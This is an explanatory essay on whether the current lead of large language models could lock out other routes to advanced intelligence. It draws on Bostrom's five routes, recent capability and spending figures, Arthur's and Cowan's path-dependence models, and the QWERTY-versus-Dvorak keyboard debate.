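# Lock-in and path dependence among routes to advanced intelligence

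## What are the routes to advanced intelligence, and when does one block another?

A route to advanced intelligence is a distinct technical way of reaching intelligence well beyond today's human level. Machine learning is one route, and running a working model of a brain on a computer would be another. In The Conversation in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, described several paths that should get there eventually, but said nobody knew which would get there first. One of these paths, large AI models descended from large language models (LLMs), has since pulled far ahead. LLMs are neural networks that engineers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and act.

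An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. The lead that LLMs now hold may be path-dependent. If so, the route that happened to attract money first could delay the others for decades, including one that would have turned out better. But if LLMs had never worked, the other routes might be just where they are now, or worse off, because AI supplies tools they need.

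### Bostrom's five routes

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known list of routes. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online study guide to the book, lists the five routes he considers: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

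On the AI route, people write or train software that can learn, cope with uncertainty and form concepts. They might derive it from mathematical first principles, borrow a few ideas from the brain (neuromorphic AI) or use massive computing power to search for a design that works. A modest system might then improve its own design.

Whole brain emulation means running a working model of a particular brain, or of a typical one, on a computer. Technicians would preserve a brain, slice it thinly and image the slices under microscopes. Software would then extract the connectome, a map of all the neurons and their connections, and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves.

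Biological enhancement would raise human intelligence. Better nutrition brings modest gains, but genetic methods could bring larger ones. *SRG 4*, the study guide's next instalment, highlights two: iterated embryo selection, which fits many rounds of selection into a single human generation, and "spell-checking", which removes the harmful mutations that every genome carries.

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. In principle, an implant could add perfect recall or fast arithmetic, but the devices surgeons implant today are medical. Precision Neuroscience (2026), an American manufacturer, reports more than 100 patient procedures and real-time decoding of intended movement.

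A network or organisation could become superintelligent as a whole without any member becoming cleverer. Better communication, incentives and ways of pooling information make a group more capable, and Bostrom treats the internet as one candidate for such a system.

According to *SRG 4*, he thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence, but expected both emulation and biological enhancement to succeed after enough incremental progress in existing technologies. In 2014 he found the path to AI less clear and possibly discontinuous, yet AI is now the leading route. Specialists disagreed about emulation. Bostrom and Müller surveyed researchers on which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. At conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work), 46% of respondents included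 brain emulation among their choices. None of the respondents drawn from the hundred most-cited authors in AI did.

Listing five separate routes is a simplification, because progress on one can help another. Economists call this kind of effect a spillover. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a diagram of the book's argument, has arrows running from biological enhancement and from better organisations to both AI and emulation, since smarter or better-coordinated people would do better research on either. Bostrom expected work on emulation to spill over into neuromorphic AI before anyone completed an emulation.

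### Two levels of competition

AI competes with the other four routes, and designs within AI compete with one another. Most LLMs use the transformer, a neural network design published in 2017. Some researchers instead work on networks with a different internal structure, programs that manipulate explicit rules, or hardware modelled more closely on neurons. If one of these displaced the transformer, AI would still be the leading route, and work on brain emulation might hardly be affected.

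A leading AI design could shut out rival designs while leaving the biological routes almost untouched, because the two kinds of rival need different inputs. A new AI design needs much the same chips, programmers, training data and software as a transformer, so its backers compete with the leader for them. Brain emulation needs microscopes and brain tissue, and embryo selection needs genetic data on very large numbers of people. Those inputs overlap far less with what an AI company buys. Evidence about lock-in among AI designs therefore does not settle whether AI blocks the biological routes, or vice versa.

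### How large the lead is

Capability is the harder half to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. METR revised its measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Drawing on reporting by The Information about the main result, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

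Those are mostly tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measurements from inside a laboratory are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like these as proof that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice, because their designers have to choose tasks that a machine can score. The gap between the two measurements supports him on the current level of ability, since METR's tasks give a time horizon of a working week, while OpenAI's agents failed more than half of tasks that take two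 to four hours. But doubling the success rate in seven months is still fast, and no other route has shown comparable progress. Nobody has emulated a human brain or used an implant to make a healthy person a better scientist.

According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. These totals overstate spending on AI because they include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but AI is driving the increase.

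PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) records $4.32 billion of financing for 31 brain-interface companies since 2011. The four technology firms invested that much about every two days in the third quarter. Their figure is investment in plant, whereas the index tracks money raised by young companies. PL Neuro describes its coverage as partial, and the index also includes makers of retinal implants and other devices with no bearing on superintelligence. Even if the index missed nine tenths of the money, the gap would still be very large.

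A spending lead of this size can shrink, because the firms can keep spending at this pace only while investors and lenders tolerate it. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had swung to minus $42.4 billion over the past year, and that Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its results.

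### Five reasons why a rival falls behind

When one route has a large lead and a rival route remains small, there are at least five possible explanations, and they are easy to confuse. This pattern alone does not show that the lead kept the rival small.

The leading route may simply be better. Pocket calculators replaced slide rules in the 1970s because they were faster and more exact. Slide-rule makers lost their market, but few engineers who had used both wanted to go back to slide rules.

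Crowding out is a different process, in which the leading route takes money, people or equipment that a rival would otherwise have had. Computing capacity is the obvious example. According to Chittum, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. A small team that wants to try an unproven AI design at full scale must bid for scarce capacity against companies with paying customers. Crowding out requires a shared input, however, so an AI company that hires another thousand programmers does not deprive a fertility clinic of embryologists.

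Lock-in is a state in which a technology stays dominant because no single user would gain enough from leaving it to justify the switching costs, which include new tools, skills and equipment, even if a rival would be better in the long run. Gregory Unruh coined the term "carbon lock-in" in 1999 for the inertia of energy systems that run on fossil fuels. For example, before charging stations existed, one driver buying an electric car would not have caused any to be built. Lock-in differs from crowding out in that a rival can be well funded and technically sound and still not be adopted.

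Pre-emption occurs when one route reaches its goal first and thereby determines whether and how people pursue the others. Biological enhancement is especially vulnerable because children take time to grow up. A child born in 2027 after embryo selection would be 23 in 2050, about the age at which a scientist begins a doctorate. Bostrom's 2014 article cited a survey in which AI researchers gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2050, before that child would have published any research. That forecast now looks slow. Pre-emption need not reduce a rival route's funding until it happens, but investors who see it coming may withdraw early and leave the rival short of money.

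Finally, the rival route may be held back by problems of its own. Every route has a bottleneck, a step that limits its progress however much is spent on the other steps. Bostrom doubted brain-computer interfaces for reasons of this kind. Implants carry substantial health risks, the brain's existing channels for input (sight and hearing) and output (speech and typing) are hard to improve on, and the brain is probably limited at other points anyway. These obstacles would remain even if the AI industry shrank.

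A technology's dominance can have more than one explanation, either at the same time or at different times. For example, a technology may win on merit, then remain dominant because of lock-in after something better has appeared.

### The counterfactual test

The main way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the rival would be further along if the leader had not pulled ahead. If it would be, the lead is holding it back. If it would be in about the same place, something else is holding it back. If it would be less far along, it has gained more from the leader's spillovers than it has lost to the leader. Emulation shows how this last case could arise, since Bostrom's recipe for it relies on automated image recognition to trace the neurons, and AI researchers have improved image recognition for their own purposes.

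| Explanation | Would the rival be further along without the lead? | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is better | Perhaps, but people would still prefer the leader | Newcomers with nothing invested in either choose the leader |
| Crowding out | Yes | The rival loses staff, funds or equipment to the leader |
| Lock-in | Yes | The rival does as well or better in trials, yet users stay put |
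| Pre-emption | Not before the leader arrives, unless backers leave early; afterwards, yes | Work on the rival stops or changes purpose when the leader succeeds |
| The rival's own bottleneck | No | The obstacle is older than the lead, and extra money does not shift it |

One route can block another without causing harm. Without the calculator, manufacturers would presumably have kept refining the slide rule, and engineers would have been worse off. When one route has blocked another, we can tell whether it leads on merit or because of lock-in by asking whether well-informed people would still choose it if they could switch without expense or effort.

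How much the leading route seems to block a rival also depends heavily on what one imagines in the leader's place. If LLMs had disappointed, it is very unlikely that $700 billion a year would have gone to neuroscience and genetics instead. The four technology firms build data centres because they expect customers to pay for computing, and without that prospect they would probably have returned much of the money to shareholders or put it into other lines of business. A fair comparison would remove only the surge in AI capability and spending, and look at where the rival's own backers, staff and suppliers would then have gone.

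The test can be applied first to brain-computer interfaces. Bostrom's objections to them date from 2014, before AI had its present lead, which suggests that the route has a bottleneck of its own. AI also does not appear to have crowded out their funding. The rounds that PL Neuro dates to 2026 total at least $1.7 billion, about two fifths of all the funding in its index, in a year of record spending on data centres. The companies might have raised even more without the AI boom, or some investors might have come to them because of it, and the totals are not enough to tell which. Funding for medical implants is also weak evidence about enhancement, which would need devices that improve on a healthy brain.

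## How can an early lead become permanent?

A small early lead can become permanent when a technology has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the late nineteenth century, saw that if several firms have costs that fall as they grow, one of them will end up with the whole market. He could not work out which one, and wrote only that it would be the firm that got a good start.

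In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagined an island whose inhabitants all get cars at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. At first some keep left and others keep right. Once one side gets well ahead by chance, newcomers join it, and eventually everyone drives on the same side. The drivers have no preference for either side, so nobody could predict the outcome from their preferences, and an event as small as a dog running into the road might decide it.

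Arthur built a model of such accidents that follows the choices one at a time. Economists usually cite the version in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations of that paper and credits Arthur with showing that economists could no longer assume markets choose the best technology.

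### Two technologies, two types of adopter

Technologies A and B compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half naturally favour A and half favour B. Each adoption of a technology raises its payoff for later adopters of both types. Each adopter knows the current payoffs exactly and chooses the technology with the higher one. An observer knows everything except the order in which the two types arrive, which is the element of chance.

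Suppose that an adopter would get 20 from her favourite technology and 10 from the other if neither had any users, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its payoff. If 12 people have chosen A and 6 have chosen B, a newcomer who favours B would get 10 + 24 = 34 from A and 20 + 12 = 32 from B, so she chooses A. If only 11 people had chosen A, both payoffs would be 32, and the example assumes that adopters choose their favourite when the payoffs are equal.

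Only the difference in adopters matters here, because adding ten adopters to both technologies would raise both payoffs equally. A newcomer who favours B switches to A when A's lead, multiplied by the gain per adopter, exceeds her preference gap. In other words:

lead needed to switch > preference gap ÷ gain per adopter

In the example, this is 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so she switches to A when its lead reaches 6. From then on, both types choose A, and every newcomer adds to its lead. If B gets 6 ahead instead, both types choose B and its lead grows in the same way.

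Switching costs play no part in this model, because each person chooses only once. Lock-in comes entirely from newcomers, who own neither technology and can choose either. They may choose the leader because it has more users, even if it is not the better technology. To compare the technologies themselves, one would have to ask which one newcomers would choose if both had the same number of users.

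Arthur also found that small taxes and subsidies cannot undo lock-in. When A leads by 6, a subsidy on B of slightly more than 2 would persuade the next newcomer who favours B to choose it. When A leads by 20, the subsidy would have to exceed 30. Even then, only newcomers who favour B would choose it, and the other half would still choose A.

### Why a lead of three wins three times in four

Until one technology leads by 6, the next adopter is equally likely to be of either type, so A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one. This is a random walk. Leads of +6 and −6 are called absorbing barriers because once the lead reaches one of them, it never returns to the range between them. The appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out the barriers and derives each technology's chance of winning from the problem of a gambler who plays until he has won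 everything or gone broke.

The average lead gives the same answer more quickly. Each step is as likely to go up as down, so the average lead over many repetitions of the race stays where it started. If A leads by 3, the race must end at +6 or −6, and those results average 3 only if A wins three quarters of the time, since 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 6 = 3. From a tie, the average must be zero, so each technology wins half the time.

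The average length of the race can be calculated from the square of the lead. The next choice changes a lead of x to x + 1 or x − 1, and the squares of those two numbers average x² + 1, so the squared lead grows by one per choice on average. The race ends when the squared lead reaches 36 at either barrier, so a race that starts level takes 36 choices on average. A race that starts with a lead of 3 takes an average of 36 − 9 = 27 choices.

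| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average number of choices until lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36 |
| 1 | 58% | 35 |
| 2 | 67% | 32 |
| 3 | 75% | 27 |
| 4 | 83% | 20 |
| 5 | 92% | 11 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 |

Individual races vary widely around these averages. One race in 32 ends after only six choices because the first six adopters are all of the same type. An observer who knew everything about the two technologies and their buyers could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but when the two were tied, would have only a 50% chance of guessing which.

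Stronger returns make a lead permanent much sooner. If each adopter adds 4 instead of 2, a lead of 3 is enough and the average race takes 9 choices. If each adds 1, the necessary lead is 11 and the average race takes 121 choices. Puffert's *Path Dependence* uses a numerical version adapted from Arthur, in which the preference gap is 2 and each adopter adds only 0.1. One technology then needs a lead of 21, which takes 441 choices on average.

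Merit and popularity only shift the odds. If 60% of newcomers naturally favour A, it wins 92% of races that start level, and the minority's favourite takes the whole market in the other 8%. A stronger preference among A's supporters also helps it. If the types are again equally common but A's supporters have a preference gap of 20, they hold out until B leads by 11, and A wins 65% of the time.

So far neither technology has been better for everyone, and whichever wins, about half of later adopters would have preferred the other if both had been equally widely adopted. Arthur used a second version, in which all adopters have the same preferences, to show that adopters can end up worse off as a group. Technology A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at only 4 but rises by 3 with every ten. The first adopter chooses A, which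 makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever adopts B. Each adopter makes the best choice available at the time, but if the payoffs rise evenly, the first hundred receive a total of 1,495, compared with 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

### Constant, diminishing and exhausted returns

Under constant returns, the number of earlier adopters does not affect the payoff, so everyone chooses the technology she naturally prefers, however large the other's lead. The lead still fluctuates and can become quite large in absolute terms, but it grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 choices it would typically be around 100, which leaves each technology within about half a percentage point of a 50% share.

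Diminishing returns push the market back towards equal shares. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. If each adopter subtracts 2 from a technology's payoff, even A's natural supporters prefer B once A is 6 ahead. The barriers now reflect the walk instead of absorbing it, so neither technology can ever lead by more than 6. The order of arrival affects who buys what in the short run but has no lasting effect on market shares.

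Many real technologies probably lie between these cases, with large early gains that later run out. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if returns level off in this way. Suppose that in the main example each technology stops improving after its 20th adopter. Once B has 15 adopters, A can never be more than five improvements ahead, which is not enough to make anyone who favours B choose A. A can therefore exclude B only by taking a lead of six while B has 14 adopters or fewer, which can only happen within the first 34 choices. One technology excludes the other in about 62% of races, and both survive indefinitely in the rest. If improvement stopped after the fifth adopter, neither could exclude the other.

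In a market where technologies improve with use, an early lead threatens a rival only while the rival is immature. Assessing the threat therefore requires knowing how much the rival could still improve with use and whether anyone will use it long enough for that to happen, as well as how quickly the leading technology is improving.

Spillovers also affect lock-in. Suppose that each adopter of A adds 2 to A's payoff and 1 to B's, because some of what people learn from A is useful for B, and that adopters of B do the same for A. An extra adopter then widens the gap between the payoffs by only 1. The lead needed for lock-in rises from 6 to 11, and the average number of choices before lock-in rises from 36 to 121. If the spillover were as large as the direct gain, early leads would have no effect. Lock-in depends on how much more adoption helps a technology than its rival, so a leader can improve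 rapidly without locking out its rival.

### Where increasing returns come from

Economists have identified several sources, and a technology may benefit from more than one at once:

- Learning by doing. Manufacturers find cheaper and more reliable ways to make a product as they produce more of it. Users find faults that no laboratory test would have revealed, and designers correct them in the next version. Arthur mentions supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience of designs in the air.
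- Scale. A producer can spread the fixed cost of a design, a factory or a network over more units. A railway that carries more freight can charge less per ton, which brings it still more freight.
- Compatible tools. Components have to fit one another. Puffert points out that railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at the same time, so new wheels must fit the old track and new track must fit the old wheels. A track gauge can therefore outlive every piece of equipment built for it.
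- Trained people. Workers learn the technology that employers use, and employers buy the technology that workers know. The economist Paul David gave this explanation for the spread of the QWERTY keyboard, which other economists dispute.
- Expectations. People may choose a technology because they think others will choose it later.

Falling costs alone do not prove that any of these mechanisms is operating. In a paper on network effects, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that the costs of many new technologies have fallen because of rapid technical progress, not economies of scale. If a technology gets cheaper regardless of how many people use it, a rival may get cheaper just as fast, and the early leader then gains nothing from being ahead.

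### How expectations can decide the race

Adopters in the basic model look only at past choices. This is reasonable for someone buying a machine that will never need updates, spare parts or compatible equipment, but less so for someone choosing a technical standard, because the standard's value depends on how many people will still be using it in ten years.

Suppose that, in the main example, anyone who chooses the eventual winner also gets a bonus of 20. Before anyone has adopted either route, everyone believes that A will win. A newcomer who favours B would then get 10 + 20 = 30 from A and 20 from B. She chooses A, as does everyone after her, so A wins. If everyone had believed that B would win, B would have won instead. When A and B have the same number of adopters, this newcomer will choose A over her favourite if she thinks A's chance of winning is above 75%.

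Arthur concluded in 1983 that expectations can be self-fulfilling even if they have very little basis. In 1989 he added that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in more likely. So a respected forecast, a large order or a confident announcement could have the same effect as a real lead.

Foresight can also work against lock-in. In Arthur's second version, people who knew the payoffs of both technologies in advance might agree to start with B. Liebowitz and Margolis, who doubt that markets often settle on a worse technology, argue that a company owning B could sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. But both solutions require someone to know that B will be better. According to Puffert, Kenneth Arrow wrote in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers that Arthur's approach applies specifically when people's expectations rest on limited information. Investors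 in an untested technology usually have only limited information.

### When nobody knows which technology is better

The economist Robin Cowan studied this uncertainty in *Tortoises and Hares* (1991), which models a central planner who has complete control over the sequence of choices and can try both technologies before committing to either. The planner does better on average than an unregulated market, but one technology still comes to dominate, and it is not necessarily the better one.

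Cowan's planner faces a version of the two-armed bandit problem. Hudja and Woods, in *Strategies in the multi armed bandit*, explain the problem through a gambler who keeps choosing between slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", without knowing how well each one pays. On each turn, she can play the machine that looks best so far or try another to learn more about it. Trying another may cost her money, so at some point she may reasonably stop experimenting.

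A simplified example shows how good planning can lead to the wrong technology. Technology A is well understood and succeeds half the time. Technology B is new, and its success rate is equally likely to be 70% or 30%. A planner can use one technology a year and values a success next year at 90% of a success this year.

She should begin with B. Its expected success rate is also 50%, and what she learns from using it may be valuable for many years. If B fails in the first year, the chance that it is good falls from 50% to 30%, but she should try it again. After a second failure the chance is about 16%, which is too low to justify the likely run of poor years, so she should change to A. More generally, the best rule is to abandon B once its failures outnumber its successes by two. She learns nothing about B from using A, so she never has a reason to go back.

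If B is good, a planner who follows this rule will still abandon it in about 18% of cases. A more patient planner, who values next year's success at 99% of this year's, would abandon B only once failures outnumbered successes by four, and would lose a good B in only about 3% of cases. But anyone who discounts the future at all will give up after a bad enough start, and a good technology can always have one.

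In 1974, Michael Rothschild studied a seller choosing among a fixed set of prices without knowing how customers would respond. He found that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn how they respond. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), which describes this result, also shows how learning can stop while sales continue. In one of its examples, there are two theories of demand, and both predict that half of customers will buy at a price of 1. A seller who settles on that price will go on collecting sales data forever without finding out which theory is correct.

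Cowan combined this kind of uncertainty with increasing returns by assuming that each technology improves with use. In the simplified example, the planner already knew A's quality. If she were also unsure of A, a series of disappointments could send her back to B, so she could never rule B out permanently. Cowan's doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, shows that with learning by using, A improves while she uses it and B does not, until eventually she knows that she will never use B again.

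The thesis also contains simulations in which stronger learning effects made lock-in happen sooner and made an inferior technology more likely to win. Both effects remain conjectures, which the simulations support but do not prove. They are plausible because fast improvement rewards early commitment, which leaves less time to find out which technology is better. A technology's rapid progress after adoption is therefore weak evidence that the initial choice was right.

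Without a planner there would probably be even less testing, because a private adopter pays for a trial whose results may help everyone else. *Be My Guinea Pig* reports a laboratory experiment in which two players each chose between a safe option and a risky one of unknown value in each of two rounds. If either took the risk in the first round, the other could learn from the result, so each had a reason to let the other go first.

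### Buyers and research funders

Arthur had in mind many buyers, none of whom affects the outcome much. But in a race between routes to advanced intelligence, a few companies, governments and philanthropists provide most of the money. Some of his assumptions fit this case better than others.

Arthur counted technologies as competitors only if adopting one tends to displace the other. Rival AI designs meet this condition fairly well, but AI and embryo selection, which share few inputs, do not. They might still compete for the attention of a philanthropist with a fixed budget, or one might pre-empt the other. Arthur's random walk describes neither situation well. Pre-emption depends on which technology is completed first, and his model has no end point other than lock-in.

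With fewer adopters, small accidents have less time to accumulate. If only 12 adopters ever arrive in the main example, one technology gets the 6 ahead it needs to lock in in about 18% of races, and the rest stay unsettled. But this assumes that every adopter counts equally. If each funder's decision had the weight of three ordinary adoptions, a lead of two decisions would be enough, and the race would take four decisions on average. If it had the weight of six, the first decision would settle the race. A handful of very large firms do much of the spending on AI, so giving decisions more weight is closer to the truth there. The outcome of such a race depends less on accumulated accidents than on the judgement of a few executives, which may be mistaken.

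Unlike a small buyer, a single funder who made all hundred choices in Arthur's second version would have good reason to choose B, because it would receive the later gains as well as bear the early losses. It would have to know the payoffs in advance and be patient, since B's cumulative payoff does not catch up with A's until the 61st choice. A company may not wait that long if it expects a rival to take its customers in the meantime. It also will not want to pay for early work on B if others can copy the results for free.

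Funders can wait, change their minds or divide their money between several routes, and a funder who keeps a small team working on B continues to learn about it. Cowan's planner could not divide her resources this way, since she used only one technology in each period. But a small team on B learns more slowly than a large one, and if the returns to A are steep, even a well-informed funder may prefer to concentrate on A.

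Perfect information is the assumption that fits worst. No one knows how quickly brain emulation would advance with fifty times its present budget, or whether some untested AI design would do better than the transformer at the same scale. Cowan's bandit describes this uncertainty better than Arthur's walk does. It also suggests that the danger lies with backers who need results within a few years and therefore behave like the impatient planner. But the example assumes that each trial clearly succeeds or fails, with a chance of success proportional to the technology's quality. If a route has to reach a certain scale before it works at all, several failures at small scale may reveal almost nothing about its merit, and a funder who treats them as evidence will give up too early even by the planner's own standard.

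Expectations probably matter more in a research race than among ordinary buyers, because most of the payoff lies in the future. An investor's return from an AI company depends on what later researchers, customers and other investors do. A doctoral student who commits several years to a field depends on others' choices in much the same way. Both may have sound reasons to choose the popular route even if they privately think another is better.

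It is less clear whether returns to the leading route will keep increasing. METR's time horizons give no sign that returns have levelled off. But only gains from wide adoption count as increasing returns in Arthur's sense, and the time horizons cannot separate these from gains due to higher spending, which has also risen quickly, or to ideas that rivals could use too.

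## Have early leads locked in worse technologies before?

Economists have debated this question since 1985, mostly using the typewriter keyboard as their example. The economic historian Paul David argued that the standard QWERTY keyboard was a poor design that won by accident and that nobody could then replace. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that QWERTY had never beaten a better keyboard. The dispute grew to include what counts as a mistake when a market settles on one technology.

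### David's account of QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) starts with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried his machine's letters tended to collide and jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The arms hit the paper out of her sight, so she might type a string of repeated letters before noticing a jam. Sholes spent six years improving the machine, and rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the collisions. In 1873 the gun maker Remington took over manufacture. Its mechanics finished the layout, which had every letter of "TYPE WRITER" in one row so that salesmen could type the name quickly.

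Many popular accounts add that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. Arthur repeats this in an article by IIASA, an Austrian research institute, but David mentions only the jamming. According to *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), the layout came as close to the best solution to jamming as anyone could expect with the resources of 1873. QWERTY was therefore a good design for the first typewriters, but this doesn't explain why people kept using it after those machines were replaced.

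QWERTY had only a small lead at first. Remington's typewriter business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival makers soon found ways to print without type arms that could collide, which left them free to rearrange the keys. Two successful machines, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

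David thinks touch typing made QWERTY the standard. Typists began working from memory in the late 1880s, and the method developed on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices then had a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Rearranging a machine's keys was cheaper than retraining a typist, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without colliding arms began to offer QWERTY as an option. The industry settled on QWERTY just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

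David compares typists' decisions to draws from an urn to show why early choices matter. The urn starts with one red and one white ball, and whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red next time rises from 50% to 67%. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red raises the chance only to 50.5%. In this simple version, the colours can settle at any proportions. One colour takes over completely, as QWERTY did, only if the leading colour's chance of being drawn is greater than its share of the urn.

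### Was the Dvorak keyboard better?

In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a keyboard that he claimed was faster, less tiring and easier to learn. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which found that retraining typists on the new keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). *Typing Errors*, their 1996 summary for general readers in the magazine *Reason*, describes a long search for the Navy report. Several major libraries did not have it, and the pair finally found a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International. They suspected that scholars who cited the report had never read it.

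In the experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak machines and went from 32 to 56 words a minute in 83 hours, a gain of 75%. A second group of 18 took further training on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and gained 28%. But the experimenters measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, while they compared the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.

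Correcting that would still leave the Dvorak group with the larger gain in words per minute. But the report doesn't include enough data to correct for the averaging at the end, and the groups may not have been comparable. The Dvorak trainees had good manual dexterity for people who typed so slowly, so they probably had room to improve on any keyboard. Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University later reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself while serving in the Navy, and Dvorak owned the patent.

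Strong ran his own test in the 1950s for the US General Services Administration. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions on Dvorak keyboards to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Strong advised the government to give its typists more practice on QWERTY. Two small studies in the 1970s also found that typists needed about 100 hours to roughly regain their old speed.

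These tests help employers decide whether to retrain typists who already know QWERTY. They are weaker evidence about which layout is better, because the Dvorak typists had to unlearn old habits. A fair comparison would train similar beginners on each layout, but Dvorak's trials with beginners compared pupils of different ages, in different schools, who took different tests.

The remaining estimates of Dvorak's advantage are modest. Puffert notes that the ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put it at 2% to 6% at most, while Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimated about 10%. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, she must type for another 2,000 hours to make up the lost time. That is about a year of full-time typing, or eight years at an hour each working day. A 10% advantage would halve these times. In either case she could not make up the lost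 time within ten days, and most experienced typists therefore have little reason to switch.

A beginner needs no retraining, so if Dvorak is even slightly faster, her only good reason to choose QWERTY is that most keyboards she comes across will have it. This is the mechanism David described. Computers have weakened this reason because users can reassign the keys in software, yet few people have switched. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that Dvorak has no real advantage. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, accepts that QWERTY was technically inefficient, but only from Dvorak's invention until the personal computer. Take-up would also be low if Dvorak's advantage were real but too small for most people to bother with.

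The two sides also disagree about how QWERTY won. Popular histories emphasize a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, when a touch typist on a Remington beat a man who typed with a few fingers on a rival machine, the Caligraph. Liebowitz and Margolis searched old newspapers and found many such contests. Within weeks, a Caligraph typist, Thomas Osborne, had reached 126 words a minute in Toronto. They inferred that QWERTY had beaten capable rivals on merit. Puffert points out that this does not refute David's explanation, which rested on who taught touch typing, not on who won contests. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that rival makers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was taking over.

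### Three degrees of path dependence

Economists fought for decades over a small loss of typing speed because both sides saw consequences for policy. If markets often settle on bad technologies, governments have more reason to intervene. Lock-in arguments, with QWERTY as their main example, featured in the American antitrust cases against Microsoft in the 1990s.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, tried to separate the claims that support intervention from those that do not. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

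- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part his hair on the left may do so for life, and lose nothing by it.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- Third-degree: people end up with the worse option even though they had a feasible way to recognise and obtain a better one, at a cost below the benefit.

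They illustrate the degrees with VHS and Sony's Betamax, the home video formats of the 1970s and 1980s. The victory of VHS would be first-degree if the formats had been equally good. It would be second-degree if Betamax had been worse at first but later turned out to have more potential. It would be third-degree if most buyers had preferred Betamax from the start, but each had bought VHS because they did not know the others preferred Betamax too.

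In their view, only the last of these is a market failure, because an outcome is inefficient only if people could actually have had something better. Buyers who made the best choice they could with the available information may regret it later, but no policy could have given them knowledge that did not exist. Likewise, if persuading everyone to change format would cost more than the change is worth, keeping the old format is efficient. And if a change is worth more than it costs, someone can usually make money by bringing it about. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore expect known and avoidable mistakes to be rare. The Navy study mattered so much to them because retraining that paid for itself in ten days would have made QWERTY a mistake of exactly this kind.

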